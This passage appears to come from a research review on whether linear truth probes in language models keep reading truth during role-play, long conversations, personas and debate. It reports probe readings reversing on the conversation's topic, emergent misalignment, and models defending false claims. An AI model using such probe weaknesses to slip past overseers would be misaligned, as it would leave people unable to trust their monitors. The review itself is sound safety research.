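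The researchers suspected that this probe tracked whichever behaviour the model treated as correct, the aliasing problem that Jayabahu later described. They used a remedy similar to Jayabahu's, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and labelling them by what is actually true. They used this second probe for their main results.

The researchers chose the layer by testing generic questions in three settings: with no conversation, after the opposite-day script, and within the conversations they planned to study. This favours a layer where generic facts stay readable during those conversations, so the stability of the generic readings is partly a result of the selection. They didn't use questions about the conversations' own topics to choose the layer.

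### Conversations that reverse the answers on their own topic

One conversation, which Shanahan and Singler had already published, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions consider energy centres in the body, and eventually declares itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had produced the model's side.

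By the end of each conversation, the margin on questions about its topic had become negative, while the margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers drifted somewhat towards "false", but plotting correct and wrong answers separately still showed the reversal clearly.

The reversal appeared at around layers 24 to 26, as soon as truth became reliably readable, and persisted in later layers. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes read the truth correctly in the middle layers and reversed only closer to the output. Choosing an earlier layer would therefore have helped in Jayabahu's game but not here.

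Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share that matched the researchers' labels:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe and the answers mostly went wrong on the same topics. This is the worst case for an overseer, who wants a probe to stay correct when the model's answers are wrong. The fall on identity questions during the chakra conversation also suggests that the effect can spread a little beyond the topic being discussed, perhaps because a model that has called itself a god is less likely to describe itself as a language model.

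The figures for consciousness depend on treating "no" as the correct answer to questions like the one about qualia, and that answer is much more debatable than the answer to whether sound travels through a vacuum. The chakra conversation is therefore better evidence. In that conversation, Gemma answered every topic question wrong.

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation live, because replaying someone else's words might not reveal much about normal use. Gemma wrote its own replies, and the user's messages changed only where those replies required it. The readings reversed in much the same way as in the replay.

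### An argument between two copies of a model

The closest published experiment to a probed debate uses a script, again written by a language model, in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one saying that they are and the other that they aren't. After a few turns, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing.

This is only one script, on a question without an agreed answer, and nobody had asked Gemma to convince a judge. But the swings matter for probing debates, because a single reading could be positive or negative depending on when the researcher takes it.

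Lampinen and colleagues attribute the swings to role-play, "rather than a more fundamental change in the models' knowledge". They support this by comparing conversations with stories that the model provides at a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them more, but much less than the conversations did.

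They also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems. The model then criticises its earlier replies. This moved the topic margin a long way back towards the correct answers, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions shrank, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A smaller margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model will give worse answers.

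The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest model may just be worse at following one. The Qwen3 14B results don't help settle this, because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation began.

CCS was less robust than the labelled probe. The researchers fitted it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly with no long conversation beforehand. After the conversations, many of these probes did worse than chance on both generic and topic questions.

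A final experiment tested steering at the token before the answer, using a new direction that predicted whether the answer was "yes". Pushing Gemma's activations along this direction made "yes" more likely when there was no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. The result shows that researchers can't assume a fixed direction will have the same effect throughout a conversation. It doesn't show whether Gemma uses the direction that reversed in the main experiments, because the new direction comes from a different position in the text.

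### Role, persuasion or fit

Role-play is a plausible explanation of the swings, but there are at least two others. The text may have persuaded the model, or the probe may detect which answer fits the conversation, whether or not the model represents any character's beliefs.

The scripted argument is good evidence against lasting persuasion. Arguments for both sides accumulate in the context, so if the model weighed them, its readings should settle or drift towards one side rather than reverse each time the side changes. The readings would also reverse if the model always believed the latest speech, but a belief that lasts for a single speech would be hard to distinguish from a role.

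The stories are a limited test of persuasion because a story about people living inside the sun gives a reader no reason to think that anyone does. A sincere essay making the same claims would be a better test, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't include one.

The "fit" explanation makes the same predictions as role-play in all of these conversations. "Yes" is the natural reply to the question about qualia after a speech in which the model claims to be conscious, and "no" is the natural reply after a speech denying it. After a story, the natural reply to an ordinary factual question is a factual answer. After self-criticism, the expected answer moves back towards the truth.

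Training on opposite day rules out one version of this explanation, in which the probe's readings reverse whenever the model is explicitly told to reverse every answer, but it doesn't necessarily rule out the others. Negated training statements cancel only the direction that depends on negation. Similarly, if Gemma represents "the answer opposite day calls for" and "the answer this speaker would give" differently, the opposite-day examples might remove only the first from the probe.

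*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), helps to divide "fit" into narrower possibilities. The researchers built three sets of questions in which the correct answer conflicts with one other feature:

- *Likelihood.* A game awards points for false answers over 16 rounds, until the model considers the false answer more probable than the true one in every test pair.
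- *A character's belief.* The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and states that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- *Compliance.* The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Two of the published probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B were trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, in affirmative and negated forms. The table compares their AUROCs with those of a new probe whose training data also included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer.

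| Training data | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, no chat format | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements, as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat replies plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two probes fitted on plain facts still scored the true answer higher when the false one was more probable, but they scored the false answer higher when only the false answer followed the instructions. Nora's belief lowered their scores without reversing them. Ordinary truth probes therefore seem to depend more on what a prompt asks for than on what a character privately believes. That makes the fit explanation more plausible, at least for probes that haven't been trained on conflicting instructions.

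The tests have weaknesses. In the likelihood game, the prompt states the "factual assessment" of each question just before the answer, so a probe might succeed by checking whether the answer matches that assessment. The compliance test concerns brackets, which are very different from pages of advocacy.

The new probe was trained in nearly the same way as Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day remedy but performed much better. Its AUROC was 0.976 when true and false answers both followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", compared with 0.438 for a probe fitted on honest and dishonest instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, the model Lampinen and colleagues used, the new probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.900.

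It isn't clear why one probe kept working while the other's readings reversed. Von Klinski and colleagues tested single replies after short prompts and took their readings at the marker that ends the model's turn. Lampinen and colleagues used longer conversations and took theirs at the word "Yes" or "No". The two probes were also trained on different statements. Running both on the same transcripts would show which difference matters. Until that is done, it is too early to conclude that training on forced wrong answers solves the problem, or that it can't.

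*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of naming an answer from the effect of agreeing or objecting. Models answered short factual questions, then received a second message that asked again, agreed or objected, with or without naming an answer. Naming the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing, in every full-size model and dataset that Tran retained. Naming a plausible wrong answer made models abandon many correct answers. Whether the message also called the model wrong made little difference. In a debate, an opponent who names an answer may therefore affect the model even if the argument for it is poor.

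Tran also fitted a probe to the correctness of the models' first answers, then kept it fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model changed from a wrong answer to the correct one and fell when it did the reverse, as a truth probe's score should. But it also rose when the model repeated a mistake, on 79 of 80 such questions from one dataset. Repetition may therefore raise a probe's score for an answer, which is a concern with debaters because they keep repeating their assigned answers. The pattern had some support in a version of Llama 3 but didn't hold up on new questions in four other models.

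### Text that moves the score without a role

Some of the effect in a debate could come from the argument itself rather than from the role assigned to the model. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a statement's score changes when another sentence precedes it, without giving the model a character or a side to argue for. One of their questions asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The prompt can first assert that New York is in the northern hemisphere, then finish with "Answering the question with '(B) June' is correct" or the same sentence with "incorrect" in place of "correct".

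Let p(h) be the probe's probability for an answer without the premise and p(h; q) its probability with the premise. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q) − p(h)

A good probe's output should change in response to relevant evidence but not nonsense. The researchers replaced the premise with random characters, measured how far the probability moved, and divided this by the premise effect. A result of 1 means the random characters moved the probability as far as the real premise did. They repeated the comparison with unrelated sentences.

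On Llama-2-7B, the output of a logistic regression probe fitted without premises moved in the right direction when relevant premises were added. Its average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for answers the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. But its error score was 1.04 when the premises were random characters and 0.90 when they were unrelated sentences. Fitting a probe on prompts that included premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still substantial.

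The error scores count changes in either direction, so they don't show that irrelevant text favours any particular answer. Over many questions, some of the changes could cancel out. In a single debate, though, they could make a small gap between Canberra and Sydney meaningless.

Schouten and colleagues also compared prompts that called a premise correct with prompts that called it incorrect. A model could accept the label or rely on its own view of the premise. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of the language model OLMo leaned more towards accepting the label than the base version did. They suggest that instruction tuning makes models more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when the models would otherwise judge them false. If so, the confident claims in a debater's own transcript could have an especially strong effect on its readings.

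An intervention on Llama-2-13B shows how an argument might have this effect. Researchers pushed the activations of a premise towards the "false" end of the truth direction, then measured the score of the conclusion. Conclusions that depended on the premise became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, while conclusions that the premise contradicted became more probable. A debater's claim that Australia's parliament sits in Sydney could therefore raise the score of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" if the model first represented the claim about parliament as true.

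Text can also change the direction along which true and false answers differ. Besides the angle θ between truth directions with and without a passage in the prompt, Adarsh and colleagues measured how far apart the true and false verdicts lay. If **v** is the difference between the activations for the two verdicts, its relative magnitude is

|**v**_passage|² / |**v**_none|²

In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio averaged 1.34 for passages that agreed with what the model had learned in training and 1.20 for passages that contradicted it. The equivalent figures for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model were 1.02 and 0.98. The two verdicts therefore weren't much closer together in either model when a passage contradicted what the model had learned.

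A frozen probe can still lose the signal. Suppose it has length 1 and points along **v**_none. Its gap between true and false is then

gap = |**v**_passage| cos θ

If **v**_none also has length 1 and the ratio is 1.20, then **v**_passage has length √1.20 ≈ 1.10. A rotation of 60° leaves a gap of about 0.55, even though the true and false verdicts are slightly further apart than before. The gap is zero at 90° and negative beyond that.

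This is why Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores together. Lampinen and colleagues applied a fixed direction throughout each conversation. Their reversals show that this direction no longer ranked the topic answers correctly, but another probe might still have found the correct answers.

Adarsh and colleagues found that irrelevant text also rotates **v**. They tried random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense and unrelated passages. In Llama, passages that contradicted the model's training rotated **v** by 13 to 22 degrees more than these irrelevant texts did. But for one set of legal questions, irrelevant text rotated it more. Some of the rotation could also come from the assigned answer, which these vectors include.

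Text seems to affect models' stated views as well as their activations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task and then asked again. After a debate on moral dilemmas or safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The researchers had told each debater to take a side, so some of these changes may have occurred because the debater was still defending its case.

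Models can change position after reading a text, even with no opponent and no side to defend. Researchers asked models the same survey questions before and after giving them long political texts, and Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2% of cases. In a smaller test, they hid the 200 sentences most similar to each topic, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific facts about the topic. Their similarity search could have missed relevant passages, but the result makes it less likely that a few persuasive sentences explain all the changes.

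Geng and colleagues measured answers and actions rather than activations, so their results don't show whether a truth direction moved. They do complicate comparisons between a debater's activations and its own answer, because the transcript may already have changed that answer if the researcher asks for it at the end of the debate. The researcher needs to ask a copy of the model that hasn't seen the argument.

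### Why a debate combines both effects

A debater's role and its text usually favour the same answer. A simple model shows why this makes the probe's readings difficult to interpret. Let T be the gap between the correct and wrong answers when the model has no side and has read no argument. Let ρ be the effect of its role and α the effect of the most recent speech. Then

gap = T + ρr + αa

where r is +1 if the model has the correct side and −1 if it has the wrong one, and a is +1 or −1 according to which answer the latest speech supports.

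Immediately after a debater's own speech, r and a are equal, so the gap is T + ρ + α if the debater has the correct side and T − ρ − α if not. More readings at this point would make the estimate of ρ + α more precise, but couldn't separate ρ from α. Consultancy has the same problem because there is no opponent, so every speech supports the consultant's side. The swings in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument are also ambiguous if each reading followed a speech for the side that Gemma was playing.

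Suppose T = 1, ρ = 0.5 and α = 1, and the model has to argue for Sydney. Before anyone speaks, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the model's speech it is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and after the opponent argues for Canberra it is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The reading changes sign twice, although T and the model's assignment stay the same.

Readings at different points in a debate can therefore help separate the role's effect from the text's. The first reading contains only the role's effect, and half the difference between the other two gives α. This assumes that the opponent's speech has as much influence as the model's own and that earlier speeches have no lasting effect. Both assumptions are doubtful, since Geng and colleagues found that some changes grow as the context gets longer.

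In the opposite-day script, the announcement alone made the first probe's readings less clear, but they reversed only after two wrong answers on the model's side of the script. This is only slight evidence of how the effects combine, but if debaters behave similarly, a reading taken straight after the assignment could still favour Canberra even if one taken after the model's first speech favours Sydney.

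## Readings that hold steady while a persona speaks

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black (2026) found that truth-probe readings changed little when models played historical figures with false beliefs. The models fluently asserted outdated science as Charles Darwin or Marie Curie, but the probe still placed that science closer to false than to true. This suggests that playing a role is not enough to reverse a truth direction.

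### Falsehoods that Darwin believed

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical figures because nobody knows what an invented character such as Voldemort is supposed to think about most things, whereas the science of Darwin's day is on record. They used 15 characters, ten of them real people and five of them types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements of each kind. These are examples for Darwin:

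| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between two kinds of falsehood, which Sturgeon and colleagues call *era-believed* (the aether) and *era-false* (the orbiting Sun). They cover similar topics, so a probe that tracks truth should score them alike both before and after the model takes on the Darwin persona, while a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should score era-believed claims higher than era-false ones once the model is speaking as Darwin.

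The researchers gave models their characters in four ways:

- *System prompt.* A description of the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- *Biographical answers.* Up to 32 questions with first-person answers about the character's life, which never give the name.
- *Persona fine-tuning.* Further training on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
- *Character training.* A longer procedure that trains the model to prefer answers fitting a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

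Most of these methods worked on the main model, Llama 3.3 70B. It identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. With the 32 biographical answers, it did so only 50% of the time, because it recognised famous characters but often missed obscure ones.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained one Llama model on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. They tested it on falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities.

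They fitted the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, as raw text with no chat format. To take a reading, they put a statement in the user's message and used the activations at its last token, so the model playing Darwin was processing a sentence it had not written.

### How far the readings moved

Raw probe scores shift with the chat format, so the researchers rescaled them. If m_F is the average score of known false statements and m_T the average for known true ones, a statement with score s has the calibrated value

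z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

A typical false statement has a z of 0 and a typical true one has a z of 1. The *lift* is a statement's z after the change minus its z before. For example, if raw scores average −6 for false statements and 8 for true ones, a statement whose score moves from −6 to −5.3 has a lift of 0.7/14 = 0.05. Falsehoods believed in the persona's era moved about this far after persona fine-tuning.

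The table shows this lift alongside two behavioural results for Llama, from asking the model to defend a false claim and to reason from it.

| Change to the model | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Lift, Qwen 3 8B | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

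After persona fine-tuning on Llama, falsehoods believed in the character's era scored 0.43, while truths the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score for the falsehoods by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before the model had any character to play. Most of their distance from 0 therefore didn't come from the role.

Prompts had small effects too. On Qwen, era-believed statements rose by 0.033 relative to era-false ones, both with the system prompt and with 32 biographical answers. With the system prompt, only nine of the 15 characters showed any rise.

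The rows of the table are not fully comparable. Elsewhere in the paper, the two character-training figures appear as the rise of era-believed statements *relative to* era-false ones, whereas the fine-tuning figures are simple lifts. On Llama, using the relative measure for both at layer 56 gives +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for persona fine-tuning, so the order stays the same. On Qwen, the order depends on the probe. Probes retrained on each model give +0.09 for character training and +0.05 for persona fine-tuning, while the frozen probe gives +0.05 for character training and +0.09 for persona fine-tuning.

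The emergent misalignment figure of +0.28 is the average for denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, the two categories out of thirteen that rose most. The average rise on Llama across all thirteen, including harmless controls, is about 0.11. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs in kind from role-play, but their data support a large shift on some subjects better than a general change in what the model represents as true.

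The choice of scale also makes a large difference after character training. The training rotated the truth direction, and the original and retrained directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40. On Llama at layer 56, era-believed statements rose relative to era-false ones by 0.04 with the frozen probe and its original scale, by 0.20 with retrained probes, and by 0.39 with the original direction but new values of m_F and m_T from the trained model. If true and false statements lie closer together along the old direction after training, the denominator of z shrinks and the same movement produces a larger change in z. The shift is consistently positive, but its size is very uncertain.

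### The protection gap uses another scale

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which compares how the two kinds of falsehood change:

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

At layer 56 of Llama, the change was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.46 for biographical answers and +0.56 for character training. On a scale where 1 is the distance between typical true and false statements, these would be very large changes, and persona fine-tuning would seem to have far more effect than emergent misalignment.

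But the gaps seem to be in raw probe units. For character training on Llama, the gap of +0.56 becomes +0.04 on the calibrated scale with the frozen probe, so one calibrated unit equals roughly 14 raw units. On Qwen, a gap of +1.18 after biographical answers becomes only +0.033. If the Llama ratio also holds for the system prompt, its gap of +0.86 is about +0.06 on the calibrated scale, which agrees with the small calibrated lifts.

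A gap can be positive even when the character's beliefs don't come to look true. With the system prompt, the layer 30 readings for all three kinds of statement moved towards false: era-believed falsehoods by 0.91 raw units, truths accepted in the character's era by 1.61, and era-false statements by 1.88. The era-believed falsehoods moved least, which narrowed the difference between them and the accepted truths by 0.70 units. The role therefore did pull the reading slightly towards the character's view.

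These layer-30 figures should be read with caution. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested their raw-text probe on statements in a chat format, it ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but performed at chance between layers 24 and 30. They still report several controls at layer 30, where the probe had performed best on raw text.

### Standing by a claim under challenge

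In the first behavioural test, the researchers put each false belief, reworded as a first-person claim, into the model's own reply. The user then answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." When challenged this way on the claim that the aether carries light, the model fine-tuned as Darwin withdrew it, beginning "I confess I am no physicist". In a second test, the user asked a question whose answer would differ if the claim were true, and another model judged whether the reply was consistent with the claim.

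The model might back down from a claim without disbelieving it, because the training prompt described Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the whole pattern, because the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the true statements accepted in their era, 14% of their false beliefs, and 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The role had some effect on which claims the model defended, but truth had a much larger one.

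Character training changed Llama's behaviour far more than it changed the probe's readings. After training, Llama defended 62% of the character's false beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. An overseer who looked only at the frozen probe's +0.04 would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

Emergent misalignment also led models to defend, at high rates, ordinary factual errors unrelated to the harmful subjects. The rates in the thirteen categories didn't correlate significantly with the size of the lift. For persona fine-tuning, the scores of single statements correlated weakly (0.21) with the model's defence of them, although these scores came from layer 30.

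### What the probe may be reading

Truth probes may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues point out a further problem that makes falsehoods people believed in a past era especially awkward to test: they are plausible, unlike many of the plain errors in the data used to fit the probes.

One control replaced the biographical answers with other material. At layer 30 of Llama, the protection gap was +0.88 with the character's own biography, +0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and about +0.35 with general knowledge. Other characters' biographies produced about three quarters of the effect, so the Llama result looks more like a general effect of historical or personal context than a response to Darwin's particular beliefs. On Qwen, only the character's own biography produced a positive gap.

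The researchers also checked whether the truth direction was simply a direction for what the character would endorse. They fitted a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was 95.2% accurate. The cosine between its direction **e** and the truth direction **t** was −0.003, about what two random directions would give. If **t**·**e** = 0, pushing the activations a distance c along **e** changes the truth score by

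**t**·(c**e**) = c(**t**·**e**) = 0

The truth score is therefore distinct from the endorsement score, but the two could still rise and fall together across statements, because that also depends on how the activations vary. Ying and colleagues showed how misleading an ordinary cosine can be for this reason.

It is also unclear whether **e** represents endorsement. The second probe compares two sets of statements, so it might detect topics such as phlogiston or miasma instead. Sturgeon and colleagues call **e** the "era-topic direction" in a later check. When they removed it from the activations, 61% of Llama's shift after character training remained, which is good evidence that topic doesn't explain all of the shift. A stricter test of endorsement would keep the statement the same and switch from a character who accepts it, such as Darwin, to one who rejects it.

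### A character's belief alongside the facts

Steady truth readings would be easier to understand if models could represent a character's view separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found evidence that they can, using short stories about people with mistaken beliefs. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a co-worker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other.

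Each story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", which has one label for whether the protagonist believes it and another for whether it is true in the story. The labels agree if Noor, the protagonist, saw the milk being swapped, and are opposites if she missed it. Using both versions of the story therefore prevents either label from being predictable from the other.

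They fitted a separate probe to each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could predict the true state of the pitcher. Most did no better than chance at predicting the protagonist's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some of these heads' activations could be used to distinguish all four combinations of the two labels, so they contained information about both Noor's belief and the pitcher's actual contents.

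Mistral didn't make full use of this information. When asked directly about a protagonist's false belief, it answered correctly in 33% of cases. Pushing its activations along a direction for "true to the protagonist, false in fact" raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Random directions had no effect. Pushing along the direction for the protagonist's belief alone didn't help either, so the contrast between the two views seems to matter more for the answer than either view on its own.

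Zhu and colleagues describe the reading of the true state as the model's own belief. "True according to the story" is a safer description, because the text states that the milk was swapped and the model has no other information about Noor's café. The result makes it plausible that the advocate's position and the fact about Australia can both be read in a debater at the same time.

The stories are in the third person, whereas a debater is told to *be* the advocate. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* comes closer to that case. Researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though it is false. The model then acted as though it believed the claim when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. This evidence is only behavioural, but it shows that a false belief can be attached to a character the model plays, including the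 one with its own name.

### Truth as a type of author

Another possibility is that a truth direction marks the kind of source that tends to be right, rather than any particular speaker's belief. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) note that internet text comes from many sources, none of which is right about everything. Sources that are reliable on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style or agreement with certain facts. A model that groups these sources into a "truthful persona" can infer from context whether an author belongs to that group and predict the text accordingly. It could then separate true statements from false ones without labels.

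Joshi and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that a probe could partly predict whether the model Alpaca would answer a question truthfully before Alpaca began answering. The probe's score on a measure combining precision and recall peaked at about 65%, which was above chance but far from reliable. Because the answer didn't exist yet, they suggest that the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

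They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the training probably changed which kind of author the model imitated. The improvement was small on a different set of misconceptions, from 54% to 59%, although training on untruthful answers still had a large effect.

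The most controlled evidence comes from a four-layer model that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic by simulated authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning of op was addition and the false one was subtraction, op(3, 2) was 5 when an author used the true meaning and 1 when an author used the false one. In one version of the data, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each author was truthful about different operators. Probes generalised better to new operators when the data included a consistently truthful group.

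The researchers also introduced an author who was truthful on three operators and asked the model to continue as that author on a fourth. The model gave the true answer when the data included a truthful group, but otherwise it tended to give the false answer, because the most similar author it had seen was wrong about that operator. These experiments show that authorship can produce something like a truth direction, but not that the direction in a large model comes from authorship. The artificial data also named each author, whereas a real model would have to infer the author from the text.

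Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, offer some support from larger models. They averaged the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model while it played honest characters, such as a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. Probes that used only the three main directions of variation among these characters usually transferred better to new deception datasets than probes that used all the activations, though they were sometimes worse on the dataset used for fitting. The type of speaker therefore seems to be a fairly general signal, although these probes detect deceptive behaviour rather than whether a statement is true.

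If a truth direction marks reliable authors, a probe on a debater might respond to *how* the model argues. Sydney's score could be higher when the case for it is written like an encyclopaedia than when the same case is written like a conspiracy blog. Style had little chance to affect the scores of Sturgeon and colleagues' statements, which had to be short, plain sentences with no hedging and no first person. Before the model took on a character, era-believed and era-false statements had almost the same scores, so a theory didn't score as true just because careful authors had once defended it.

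### Where stable and reversed readings differ

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals in their conversations to role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues also induced role-play, but the two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Historical characters | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Small shifts | Reversal on the topic of the conversation |
| Token read | Last token of a full statement | The word "Yes" or "No" |
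| Whose turn | The user's | The model's |
| Source of the role | System prompt, biographical answers or fine-tuning | Accumulated dialogue |
| Earlier text | Mostly the character's life and manner | The same topic as the test questions |
| Probe's fitting data | Plain statements as raw text | Yes–no questions, with and without the opposite-day script |
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |

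The topic of the questions is the best-tested difference between readings that reverse and readings that hold steady. Lampinen and colleagues used the same probe after the same conversation and found that its readings reversed on the topic under discussion but not on general facts. The biographical answers also form a dialogue in which the model speaks as someone else, but they describe a life instead of arguing for the aether, and the readings didn't reverse. This suggests that 32 exchanges in character aren't enough by themselves to reverse the readings, though the role was also weaker, since the model identified itself as the character only half the time.

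A truth probe may partly respond to whether a reply does what the prompt asks, so it could matter whether a statement appears in the user's turn or the model's. A sentence in the user's message isn't a reply, so it can't obey or disobey the instruction to be Darwin. A probe that responded strongly to obedience could therefore look stable in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment. They report that scoring the statements in the model's turn didn't significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite for this compares original and retrained probes and gives no figures for the change of turn.

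Von Klinski and colleagues separately tested the same Llama model with 15 prompts, including the flat-earther one, that described a character without dictating answers. After each prompt, they placed both true and false replies in the model's turn. A probe fitted on plain statements as raw text had an AUROC of 0.607, and one fitted on the same statements as chat replies had 0.885. Reading the model's turn may therefore weaken a plain truth probe considerably, but under a single character prompt it didn't reverse the ranking of true and false replies.

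The same comparison shows that fitting data matter, since changing only the fitting format and the token the probe reads raised the AUROC by almost 0.3. Adding forced wrong answers and a third topic helped further. But fitting data don't clearly explain the reversals in conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals whether or not the fitting data included opposite-day examples, and nobody has tested their probe on the historical characters or Sturgeon and colleagues' probe on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

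The effect of token choice is untested. The last token of "The aether transmits light" completes a claim, whereas "Yes" depends on the question for its meaning and also expresses agreement. A probe at "Yes" might therefore be more sensitive to what the speaker would agree to.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the choice of model. Lampinen and colleagues' main results come from Gemma, and von Klinski and colleagues found that earlier probes often failed more badly under character prompts on two Gemma models than on Llama.

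Finally, the two studies measure different things. Lampinen and colleagues compare the right and wrong answers to each question. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly compare averages for two groups of false statements and don't pair each falsehood with its correction. Era-believed falsehoods remained below accepted truths on average, but the ranking could still have reversed for a few of them.

### One instruction, or many pages of argument

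These results fill three of the four combinations that matter for a debater:

| | After one character prompt | Deep in a conversation on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the user's turn | Small shifts (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Not tested in these studies |
| Reply in the model's turn | Weaker but not reversed with plain probes (von Klinski and colleagues) | Reversed (Lampinen and colleagues) |

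An untested case would separate two explanations of the reversals: a debater argues for Sydney over several turns, and then the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" comes from the user. If accumulated text on the topic is enough to cause the reversals, Sydney should score higher than Canberra. If the statement must also be the model's own reply, Canberra should still score higher, however long the argument.

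In the earlier formula for a debater's gap, T + ρr + αa, ρ is the effect of the role and α is the effect of the latest speech. The results with historical characters suggest that ρ is small in the user's turn, and von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest that it can be larger in the model's turn. Neither study estimates α, because neither takes readings after an argument.

A debater's prompt also differs from a character prompt in that it assigns an answer. A consultant's prompt names Sydney, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' description of Darwin doesn't specify an answer about the aether. In von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test, one explicit instruction was enough to reverse plain truth probes. A plain truth probe could therefore score Sydney above Canberra in the debater's own turn even before the debate begins, while still scoring Canberra higher in the user's turn. A probe fitted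 on forced wrong answers should score Canberra higher in both turns, at least before the debate begins.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *Personascope* that a two-sentence system prompt could induce a persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning on models that take on roles readily. Llama 3.3 70B was one of those models, so the steady readings on it don't necessarily mean that its personas were shallow. The readings may have held steady because neither a short prompt nor a biography supplies pages of argument.

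## Truth, self-judgement and confidence

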